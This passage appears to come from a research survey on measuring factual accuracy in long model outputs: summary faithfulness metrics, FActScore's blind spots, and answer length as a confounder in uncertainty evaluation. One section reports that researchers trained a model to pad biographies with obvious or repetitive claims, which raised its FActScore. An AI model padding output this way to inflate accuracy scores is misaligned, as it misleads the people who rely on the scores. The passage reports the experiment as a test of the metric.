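The whole study has the same limit, because it contains no human judgments of whether the metrics were right. It measures stability under rewriting, and a metric that gave every summary 0.5 would be perfectly stable. Still, the low scores for the original summaries suggest a problem, because people wrote those summaries. MiniCheck's average score for the story summaries was only 0.15 with retrieved snippets, but 0.56 in the main test with the full story, so the search apparently often missed the evidence.

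### Agreement with human labels

Human labels for long summaries are scarce. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found that 73% included no human evaluation of long summaries. Its own annotators judged 120 summaries of stories and medical articles clause by clause, and each summary's score was the share of its clauses that were supported. On the stories, annotators were more consistent when judging clauses than when rating whole summaries, with a standard deviation between annotators of 6.8 points out of 100 compared with 18.5.

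Bishop and colleagues built a second dataset, LongSciVerify, from scientific articles on PubMed and arXiv. They compared automatic metrics with the human scores on both datasets, using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of summary pairs that the metric and the humans rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways, with zero meaning no relation.

| Metric | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval, PubMed |
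|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC (trained on artificial errors) | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

LongDocFACTScore is BARTScore combined with the search procedure, so its lead over plain BARTScore comes from searching the whole source and scoring one sentence at a time. Plain BARTScore truncates sources that are too long.

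The lead is less certain than it looks because each column covers only 40 or 45 summaries. With so few, unrelated rankings often produce a tau of 0.1 in either direction. The LongSciVerify labels may also favor the new method. Annotators judged three sentences from each summary against two snippets that a similarity search had chosen, and the metric selects its evidence in much the same way. Where the search missed the evidence, the annotators would have missed it too. LongEval's annotators considered the whole article, and on that dataset LongDocFACTScore was hardly better than counting shared word pairs.

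Stronger models do much better on the same 40 LongEval summaries. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) reports a tau of 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, with both models judging each sentence. Nguyen and colleagues reach up to 0.68 on long documents with their question-answering check. So the weak results in the table reflect older models as well as long text.

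Zhong and Litman also ran a smaller MiniCheck model on whole summaries and sentence by sentence. Judging sentence by sentence raised its tau from 0.17 to 0.30 on LongEval and from 0.27 to 0.56 on the PubMed part of LongSciVerify. It also raised the model's mean AUROC from 0.56 to 0.68 on DiverSumm, a collection of summaries from five domains. The model and the summaries were the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that judging a long summary all at once hurts performance, as it did with translations.

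### How an average hides a false sentence

Most methods score each sentence and then average the scores. Suppose all 40 sentences in a summary score 1, and someone replaces one with a fabrication that scores 0. The average falls from 1 to 0.975, which is the most any single sentence can change it. In a two-sentence summary, the same fabrication lowers the average by 0.5.

Real scores for true sentences also vary. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their average is 0.14 for two sentences and 0.03 for 40. The fabrication can be clearly distinguished from this noise in the short summary but not in the long one, because the effect of one error on the average is inversely proportional to the number of sentences, while the noise is inversely proportional only to its square root.

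This arithmetic holds for sentence scores from any source. It also applies to an average of confidence scores across a report's claims or an agent's turns.

An average is still the right way to estimate what share of a text is unsupported, and the estimate gets more precise as the text grows. But it is poor at detecting a single serious error. The minimum drops to 0 after one fabrication, however long the text is. But if a checker wrongly flags 10% of true sentences, using the minimum will raise a false alarm on 19% of faultless two-sentence summaries and more than 98% of faultless 40-sentence summaries.

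Laban and colleagues got 72.1% balanced accuracy by averaging sentence scores and 68.8% by taking the minimum. Their summaries seldom had more than three sentences, so this is weak evidence about which rule is better for a 40-sentence summary. *Faithful by Design* (2026) still uses averaging, scoring 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by their mean entailment probability and by the share of sentences whose probability exceeds 0.5.

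The human labels may themselves favor averaging. In LongEval and LongSciVerify, they are averages by construction. Other benchmarks have one label per summary, and a summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule by having five language models judge each sentence and comparing the human labels with the average and the minimum of those judgments. The average correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on two others.

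Part of this could come from model errors, which harm the minimum more. The researchers measured the models' error rates and found them low enough for their argument to hold. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The evidence was weakest on DiverSumm, which has the longest summaries, so it doesn't show that annotators overlook more as texts grow. But when a summary is labeled faithful despite an isolated error, a metric that gives the error little weight will look more accurate than a stricter one.

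### Using the structure of the text

Zhong and Litman reply that sentences should not all count the same. They analyzed summaries with a parser that arranges a text as a tree, showing which parts are central and which merely support them. Unsupported statements were more common in complex sentences and in less central ones. Their method, StructScore, uses these features to adjust each sentence's score before averaging. The first adjustment is

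f(sᵢ) = sᵢ^(1 + x̄ − xᵢ)

where sᵢ is now the score of sentence i, xᵢ measures how central the sentence is, and x̄ is the mean of xᵢ over the summary. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a larger exponent lowers them. A score of 0.80 in a sentence whose centrality is 0.3 below the mean becomes 0.80^1.3, or about 0.75. Another exponent lowers the scores of structurally complex sentences. StructScore also uses the parser to divide the source into coherent segments in place of blocks of fixed length.

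These are the AUROC results for the smaller MiniCheck model, scoring sentence by sentence:

| Method | Government reports | arXiv papers | Mean of DiverSumm's five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.832 | 0.787 | 0.680 |
| Adjusted scores | 0.848 | 0.794 | 0.683 |
| New source segments | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.684 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.673 |

The gains on government reports and scientific papers are substantial, but most come from dividing the source differently, which helps the checker find evidence. Adjusting the scores adds at most one or two points, except with AlignScore, where it added nearly four points on the scientific papers and three on a set of 50 legal summaries but slightly lowered the mean over the five domains. Dividing the source differently lowered AlignScore's result on the legal summaries from 0.735 to 0.594. Structure can therefore help, but the benefit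 depends on the kind of document and the underlying model.

Only the improvement in finding evidence cannot be used in an uncertainty score that works without a source. Adjusting the scores could also be used there, but it does not prevent dilution. Zhong and Litman still average the adjusted scores, which lie between 0 and 1, so one fabricated sentence among 40 can change the result by at most 0.025.

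## Long answers: word overlap and claim-by-claim fact checking

Unlike a summary, an answer to an open question such as "What causes traffic?" isn't limited to what a source supports, so two good answers may share few facts and even fewer words. Short-answer tests work because there are few acceptable answers. Exact match, the strictest test, counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a reference, and a paragraph almost never is. Researchers therefore scored long answers by word overlap, mostly with ROUGE-L.

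### Repeating the question as an answer

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE-L on ELI5, a set of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They compared their own system, which had topped the public leaderboard, with two methods that don't answer the question: repeating the question five times, and copying a random answer to another question. They also scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers.

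| Answer | ROUGE-L (validation set) |
|---|---|
| RAG (searches Wikipedia, then writes) | 16.1 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR (searches Wikipedia, then writes) | 18.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than both of the older systems here, and higher than RAG on a separate test set. The new system scored higher than the human answers, but raters who compared the two preferred the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%. The human score may be somewhat too low, because forum users can read earlier answers and may try to add something different, but this doesn't affect the raters' preferences.

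To test uncertainty scores on short answers, Kuhn and colleagues labelled answers right or wrong using a cut-off of 0.3, which is 30 on the scale used here. The same cut-off would label a typical human answer on ELI5 wrong, so the labels would not separate good answers from bad ones.

### Comparing metrics with expert preferences

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, from biology to history, to choose the better answer in each of many pairs, with some answers from Reddit and some from GPT-3. ROUGE scored the expert's choice higher in 58% of pairs. Guessing would match the expert in 50%, and experts agreed with each other in 80%. Always picking the longer answer matched the expert in 68%, and the best metric, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, did so in 69%.

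The ROUGE figure comes from only 109 pairs, so its margin of error is nearly ten points and it may be no better than guessing. Results were similar on a larger set of 1,923 pairs, written by OpenAI's WebGPT and judged by crowd workers, where ROUGE scored 53% and length scored 57%.

In their explanations, the experts mentioned factual accuracy most often. They also cared about completeness, and they disagreed partly because they weighed such qualities differently. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each quality separately. Their results for QAFactEval, a question-answering check developed for summaries, support this recommendation. The check matched 69% of human judgments about factual accuracy but only 50% to 54% of overall preferences.

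Newer metrics are still unreliable for individual answers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares expert preferences with ScholarQA-CS2, a metric that averages four measures of an answer's quality. The correlation was 0.70 for whole systems, with one system excluded, but only 0.25 for individual answers, using all the data.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Overall quality may be too vague for a single score, but a checker can test facts one at a time. In the method of Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, a language model splits a text into claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A person or another model then compares each claim with a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score of a text y is the share of its claims A that the source C supports:

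f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a], summed over the claims a in A

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it does not refuse.

Suppose a model writes that George Orwell was an English novelist, born in London in 1903, and adds in a second sentence that he fought in the Spanish Civil War and wrote *Animal Farm*. The two sentences make six claims: that he was English, was a novelist, was born in London, was born in 1903, fought in the war, and wrote the book. Orwell was born in India, so five of the six claims are right and the score is 83%. Scoring whole sentences would give 50%, because the wrong birthplace makes the entire first sentence count as wrong. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims like this.

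Min and colleagues had annotators check biographies of 183 people claim by claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Claims later in a biography were wrong more often. Min and colleagues conclude that testing only short answers may not show how accurate a model is, because it misses these later errors.

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so they also automated the procedure. The best automatic version produced average scores within two percentage points of the human ones. With retrieved passages, ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small model based on Llama, but most of its mistakes were accepting false claims. It therefore rated 65.1% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies as true, compared with 58.3% for the human checkers. The Llama checker, combined with a second test, gave 58.7% because its wrong acceptances and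 wrong rejections largely cancelled out. An accurate average is therefore weak evidence that the verdict on any one claim is right.

### True claims about different people

FActScore treats a text as accurate if all its claims are. Chiang and Lee (2024) show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that this assumption can fail. They had Llama-2-13B-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley, and it gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Readers would think the biography was about one man, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim.

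Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page Cᵢ that best fits each group i, and checks the whole group against that page alone:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a], with the inner sum over the claims a in group i

A biography of John Hemming, for example, combined facts about three men of that name. Its FActScore was 100% and its D-FActScore 71%.

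For a larger test, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for a name, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Annotators checked 100 biographies per model:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
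| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at keeping different people's facts separate. The automatic version of D-FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 does the grouping, ranks the models correctly but misses many of the mix-ups. The tests used old models and deliberately difficult names, so the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use today.

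Grouping by person also fails to catch other false connections. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first.

### True events in the wrong order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) builds misleading stories out of true events. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. If the story mentions her going out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence.

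They started from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the last. The mildest shuffle reversed the order of 5% to 15% of event pairs, and the strongest reversed 80% to 90%. Annotators checked 200 of the stories and found that, at every level of shuffling, at least 96% had changed in meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

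Each method then scored the true summaries and the false stories against the source. These are the AUROC results:

| Method | Unit of judgment | Strongest shuffle | Mildest shuffle | Mean of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Claim | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | Claim and order of events | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

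FActScore did no better than chance. It used GPT-4o-mini too, so the model was not the problem, and a better fact checker would hardly help because the claims are true. AlignScore's small advantage stays the same however strong the shuffle, so it may come from differences in wording between the original summaries and the rewritten stories rather than from order.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' repair. It separates events from descriptions, checks both against the source, and compares the order of the supported events in the two texts:

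DoveScore = α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D

S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the same share for descriptions, and α is the share of claims that are events. S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but 30% of its event pairs are in the wrong order, its FActScore is 1 and its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

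This is a large improvement on FActScore, but only one point better than asking the same model about the whole text. It still ranks the false story above the true one in about a third of pairs. Stronger models may well do better with either method.

Judging summaries one sentence at a time worked better than judging each summary as a whole, because the errors lay within sentences. Here the error lies between sentences, so splitting the text removes the evidence of it. Focus Sentence Prompting, the translation method that asks about one sentence while showing the whole text, might combine the advantages of both approaches, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

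### Claims that lose their context

Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. *CREDENCE* (2026) discusses the claim that a Facebook post says a series of 11 photos dates from the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's splitter split it into two claims that put less emphasis on the post as the source. A checker may then judge the photos instead of what the post says about them.

Restoring all the context to every claim would defeat the purpose of splitting the answer into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) therefore argues that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. A vague reference to a court decision is harmless if only one decision fits. But the claim that Dick Hanley died in 1970 becomes false once it specifies the swimmer, so the claim has to include that context.

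### Different splitters, different scores

There is no single correct way to split a text into claims. If the splitter keeps "born in London in 1903" as one claim, the Orwell biography has four right claims out of five, or 80%. If it instead keeps the original six claims and adds that Orwell was a writer and that *Animal Farm* is a book, the biography has seven right claims out of eight, or 88%.

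Published methods for splitting text into claims produce different numbers of claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites averages from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, depending on the method. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) finds that FActScore also depends on the splitting method, and that a higher score doesn't imply a better split.

Changing the splitter does not always change average scores much. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored biographies by Mistral-7B with two different splitters and got 54.0% and 53.9%. SAFE, which checks claims through web searches, gave 61.7%. *MedScore* (2025) likewise reports that the choice of verification method greatly changes the scores of medical answers. Two FActScore-style percentages are therefore comparable only if the splitter, the source and the checker are the same.

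Splitting doesn't reliably make the checking more accurate either. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Splitting raised F1, a measure of how well the verdicts match the labels, by 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence, but lowered it by 0.07 on another dataset where the parts had no evidence of their own. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting hurt the checking of numerical claims because some of the resulting questions drew the model away from the central fact.

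*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting text into claims preserves truth. It adds that even a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than it states.

### Missing facts

The Orwell biography never mentions *1984*, but this doesn't affect its score. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such omissions matter. GPT-4o answered 6,733 queries in a paragraph each, then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact falsified. For a query about the number of planets in the solar system, for example, an altered answer might list the planets without giving the total, or say there are nine.

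For open-ended queries, FActScore was 83.6% for both the original answers and those with the omission, and 78.8% for those with the error. For queries with a single right answer, Wanner and colleagues also report measures that count only the claims GPT-4o rated vital to the query:

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
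| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

The answers averaged 22 claims, so one false claim should lower FActScore by about 4.5 points, close to the six points measured. Flagging every answer with an unsupported vital claim catches nine in ten falsified answers, but it also flags 45% of the originals. Some of the originals were wrong, but probably fewer than 45%. Omissions are even harder to detect. Only the measure in the last row reflects them, and it requires a list of vital facts drawn from source documents.

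Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such a list automatically. They extract facts from retrieved documents, have a language model rate each fact k for relevance and centrality, and combine the ratings into a weight wₖ. They then calculate

weighted recall = Σ wₖ · 1[the answer covers fact k] / Σ wₖ

They conclude that models are better at precision, the share of claims that are supported, than at recall. But on one of the three datasets, LongFact, which has questions on many topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision in the unweighted results.

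Measured precision also depends heavily on the evidence. On the 183 people from Min and colleagues' FActScore study, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 13%, compared with 58% for the older ChatGPT in the original study. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be that much less accurate. The evidence yielded only about 11 facts per person and the model made 2.5 times as many claims, so many true claims probably went unsupported.

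*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) proposes two other ways of finding omissions. One links the facts from the sources in a graph and looks for gaps, and the other asks a language model what is missing.

### Scores raised by trivial claims

A model can also raise its FActScore by writing only what is obvious. Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its score rose from 54% to 83%. Training it to repeat itself instead gave a score of 78%. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 82% with obvious statements.

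Their fix, CORE, selects which claims to check. It picks the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. A claim's weight is −log P(claim | obvious facts), with obvious facts such as "this is a person", so more predictable claims weigh less. With CORE, Mistral's normal biographies scored 50%, the obvious ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%, while GPT-2's obvious ones fell below 1%. Obvious claims can inflate an average of confidence scores in the same way.

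### Errors that leave every claim intact

Any detector that scores claims separately has the form

score(y) = g(s(a₁), …, s(aₙ))

where s scores one claim without looking at the others and g combines the results, for example as a mean, minimum or product. It makes no difference whether s checks Wikipedia or measures the model's uncertainty about the claim. If two texts split into the same claims, they get the same score, however different their meanings. The reordered story about Amy and the merged biography of Dick Hanley therefore pass, as does the false "because" between Mount Fuji and Tokyo if the splitter drops it. An omission does change the list of claims, but the missing claim has no score and the others keep theirs.

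Scoring each claim more accurately cannot catch errors in how claims connect, because isolated claims lack the necessary information. If the splitter writes "the outing came before the violence" as a separate claim, a checker can reject it. D-FActScore adds information about who each claim refers to, and DoveScore adds information about the order of events, but each covers only the type of connection it was designed for. Detecting omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain, which the model's confidence in what it wrote cannot provide.

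## Answer length as a hidden cause of good validation results

Answer length can also distort the short-answer tests used to validate uncertainty methods. Answers in these tests still range from one word to a full sentence or more. If longer answers are wrong more often, or if the labelling procedure marks them wrong more often, any score that tracks length will appear to detect errors. Length is then a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the score and the correctness labels.

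### Ranking answers by length alone

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, 90 of them correct, and 100 long answers, 50 of them correct. Every short answer gets a confidence score of 1 and every long answer gets 0, regardless of content. AUROC compares each of the 140 correct answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, for a total of 8,400 pairs, and counts each tie as half.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Credit per pair |
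|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | 90 × 50 = 4,500 | 1 |
| Short | Short | 90 × 10 = 900 | ½ |
| Long | Long | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | ½ |
| Long | Short | 50 × 10 = 500 | 0 |

AUROC = (4,500 + ½ × 3,400) / 8,400 ≈ 0.74

Within either group, all the scores are equal, so every pair ties and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The score therefore can't help someone choose between two answers of the same length. Yet an AUROC of 0.74 would look respectable in a paper, since Farquhar and colleagues' averages were 0.79 for semantic entropy and about 0.70 for competing methods.

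Long answers may really be worse, for instance because the model elaborates when it doesn't know. Length is then real information about correctness, but the user could see it without an uncertainty method. The same labels could also come from a model that is right 90% of the time at both lengths, if the labelling procedure wrongly rejects 40 of the 90 correct long answers. The measured AUROC would again be 0.74, entirely because of the labelling errors, and with correct labels it would be 0.5.

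### How word overlap rejects correct answers

Labelling answers by word overlap marks correct long answers as wrong. The usual form of ROUGE-L combines precision, the share of the answer's words that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it among n words, the precision is 1/n, the recall is 1, and the combined score is 2/(n + 1). With the common cut-off of 0.3, a correct answer longer than five words is then marked wrong.

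*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replied in twelve words that Jane Austen wrote the novel and that it was published in 1813. The reference answer is "1813", so the reply scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as wrong. The incorrect answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as right.

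Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what labelling errors do to AUROC. Let p be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and q the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

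With p and q both at 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.70 has 0.66. The label errors shrink every method's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same. The ranking can change if the errors depend on something that also affects the methods' scores. For example, labels that wrongly mark long answers as incorrect raise the measured AUROC of methods that give long answers low confidence and lower it for methods that give them high confidence.

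Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and four small models, and found that the methods' ranking changed when they varied only the correctness labels. The relative ranking of raw sequence probability, perplexity (a form of length-normalized probability) and probes changed most. Two baselines that only counted tokens or characters were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from AlignScore or a 72-billion-parameter language model used as a judge.

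People then labelled 450 of the answers, with four people labelling each one. Their labels agreed best with those same two labelling methods, whose labels also showed no dependence on length. The formula for ROUGE-L recall doesn't include the answer's length, but ROUGE-L recall agreed less well with people, and a model can score well on it by listing several answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend language-model judges, checked against human labels before use on a new task. They also warn that a judge can introduce a new bias shared with the uncertainty score, for example if the same model produces both.

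Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) support this choice of labels with tests on 37 language models in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. Automatic hallucination metrics often disagreed with human judgment, and using GPT-4 as the judge gave the best overall results. They did not single out length, so their results don't show why the other metrics fail.

### Length against published detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE-L labels with labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge on answers by Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt asked for the briefest possible answers to questions from three datasets. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activations differ between sampled answers. These are the mean AUROC results.

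| Score | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |

Length beat every detector on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy came first on both with the judge's labels. Among established methods, perplexity had the steepest fall under the judge's labels, with its AUROC dropping from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The paper's headline figure of 45.9% divides this drop by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original AUROC, or about three quarters of the method's margin over guessing.

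Llama's results for semantic entropy and perplexity hardly changed, so the inflation is not universal. Mistral often ignored the request for brevity, and ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge. When the prompt included five sample answers showing the expected format, the gap narrowed to 20.9% compared with 35.8%, and perplexity's score fell less, from 0.804 to 0.632.

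The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthens them without changing the facts. The AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. This is probably because repetition pushes more of the wordy answers below the cut-off, so the labels correlate even more closely with length.

Length remained useful even with better labels. In the tests with five sample answers, the average length of ten samples reached 0.713 on Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. This conflicts with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranks last under a judge. The difference may be due to the prompts, because Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. When a prompt asks for a brief answer, extra words may well indicate a problem with the answer.

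Refusals also complicate the comparison, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, and a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer. Refusals made up about 27% of Llama's errors on NQ-Open in the five-example tests but only 5% of Mistral's, so they cannot account for much of Mistral's result. Refusals can also inflate a detector's results because it gets credit for flagging answers in which the model already admits uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that seven uncertainty-based detectors gave higher average hallucination scores to questions on which the model expressed doubt than to questions on which it was confidently wrong.

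### Why dividing by length is not enough

A length-normalized score still depends on length. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.5. If the name is the whole answer, one token long, both the raw and the normalized score are 0.5. If the model puts the name in a ten-token sentence and gives each of the other nine tokens a probability of 0.95, the raw score falls to 0.32, while the normalized score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, rises to 0.89. The model is as unsure of the name as before, but the normalized score is higher because it averages in the predictable words around the name.

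*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real outputs. For German–English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, the slope of uncertainty against length was 0.45 for raw probability and −0.08 for perplexity, so normalization left a weaker dependence in the opposite direction. Consistency scores can also depend on length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation of semantic entropy with length was 0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral.

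Vashurin and colleagues' repair is to fit a straight line to the scores as a function of length and subtract it:

corrected uncertainty = u − (α × length + β)

For translation, the correction needs no labels because translation quality, as measured by trained metrics, was largely independent of length. The correction raised the PRR, which measures how much rejecting doubtful outputs helps, by an average of 0.09 for raw probability and 0.05 for perplexity, so length had been obscuring useful information in these scores rather than making them look more useful than they were.

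In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer solutions are wrong more often. For this dataset, Vashurin and colleagues subtracted the score's trend with length, then added back the trend in accuracy with length, which they estimated from labelled examples. This raised PRR by 0.09 for perplexity but did not raise it for raw probability. A plausible explanation is that raw probability already penalized long solutions, while the length normalization in perplexity had removed this useful penalty.

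### When length is a real sign of doubt

When a problem is hard for a model, the model may try several approaches and recheck its work, and so write more. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) cites such cases to defend using the length of the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer, as a signal of uncertainty. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that Devic, Peale and colleagues' AUROC figures for trace length run from 0.62 to 0.79 in models trained to reason and from 0.56 to 0.60 in base models.

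Althoubi's own results are harder to explain as a labelling artifact, because a program compared only the final number or option letter with the reference answer, so extra words could seldom get a right answer marked wrong. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to training in reasoning, but on one mathematics benchmark Althoubi found almost the same average AUROC for reasoning models (0.87) and other models (0.88). Althoubi attributes the signal to tasks in which length can vary with difficulty.

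So length is worth including among uncertainty scores, but it transfers poorly. When Althoubi moved from that benchmark to four others, the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models. *SELFDOUBT*, a paper on reasoning models, also describes trace length as inconsistent across models. The relationship between length and quality can also reverse with the task. In Vashurin and colleagues' data, longer answers are less accurate in school mathematics, but longer one-sentence news summaries are slightly better. A score that works on short answers because it tracks length may therefore rank longer texts poorly, or in reverse order.

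Length is an even weaker signal of correctness for reports, because it depends partly on what the user asked for. It also cannot help a reader find the false claims within a report, because every claim in the report has the same report length.

### Testing what a score adds to length

A length-only baseline is the simpler of two ways to check whether an uncertainty method measures more than answer length. It ranks the same outputs by length and is scored against the same labels as the method. Althoubi recommends reporting this baseline beside any new signal, because a method that does not beat it has not been shown to measure anything other than length.

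The other check is to sort the outputs into bands of similar length and calculate the AUROC within each. The overall AUROC mixes two kinds of comparison:

AUROC = w × AUROC(same band) + (1 − w) × AUROC(different bands)

Here w is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same band. In the example with 200 answers, w is 3,400/8,400, or 0.40. The AUROC is 0.5 for pairs from the same band and 0.9 for the others, which gives 0.74 overall. A different method might reach 0.74 on both kinds of pair. Its overall AUROC would be the same, but it would also help to choose between answers of similar length.

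A method can rank answers worse than length does overall and still rank them well within length bands. Combining the method with length may then work better than using either alone. The bands must be narrow enough that length scores close to 0.5 within them. Results within bands should be reported alongside the overall figure, because they discard any real information that length carries.

Controlling for answer length can overturn a result. Althoubi counted hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in the output of Qwen3-8B and got an AUROC of 0.807 on mathematics problems. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after a regression removed the effect of length. By contrast, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, present a score that outperformed established baselines on three reasoning models both with and without length control. The score combines token entropy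 with a reading of the model's internal activations. Braun, Loose and colleagues describe reporting results both with and without length control as an emerging practice.

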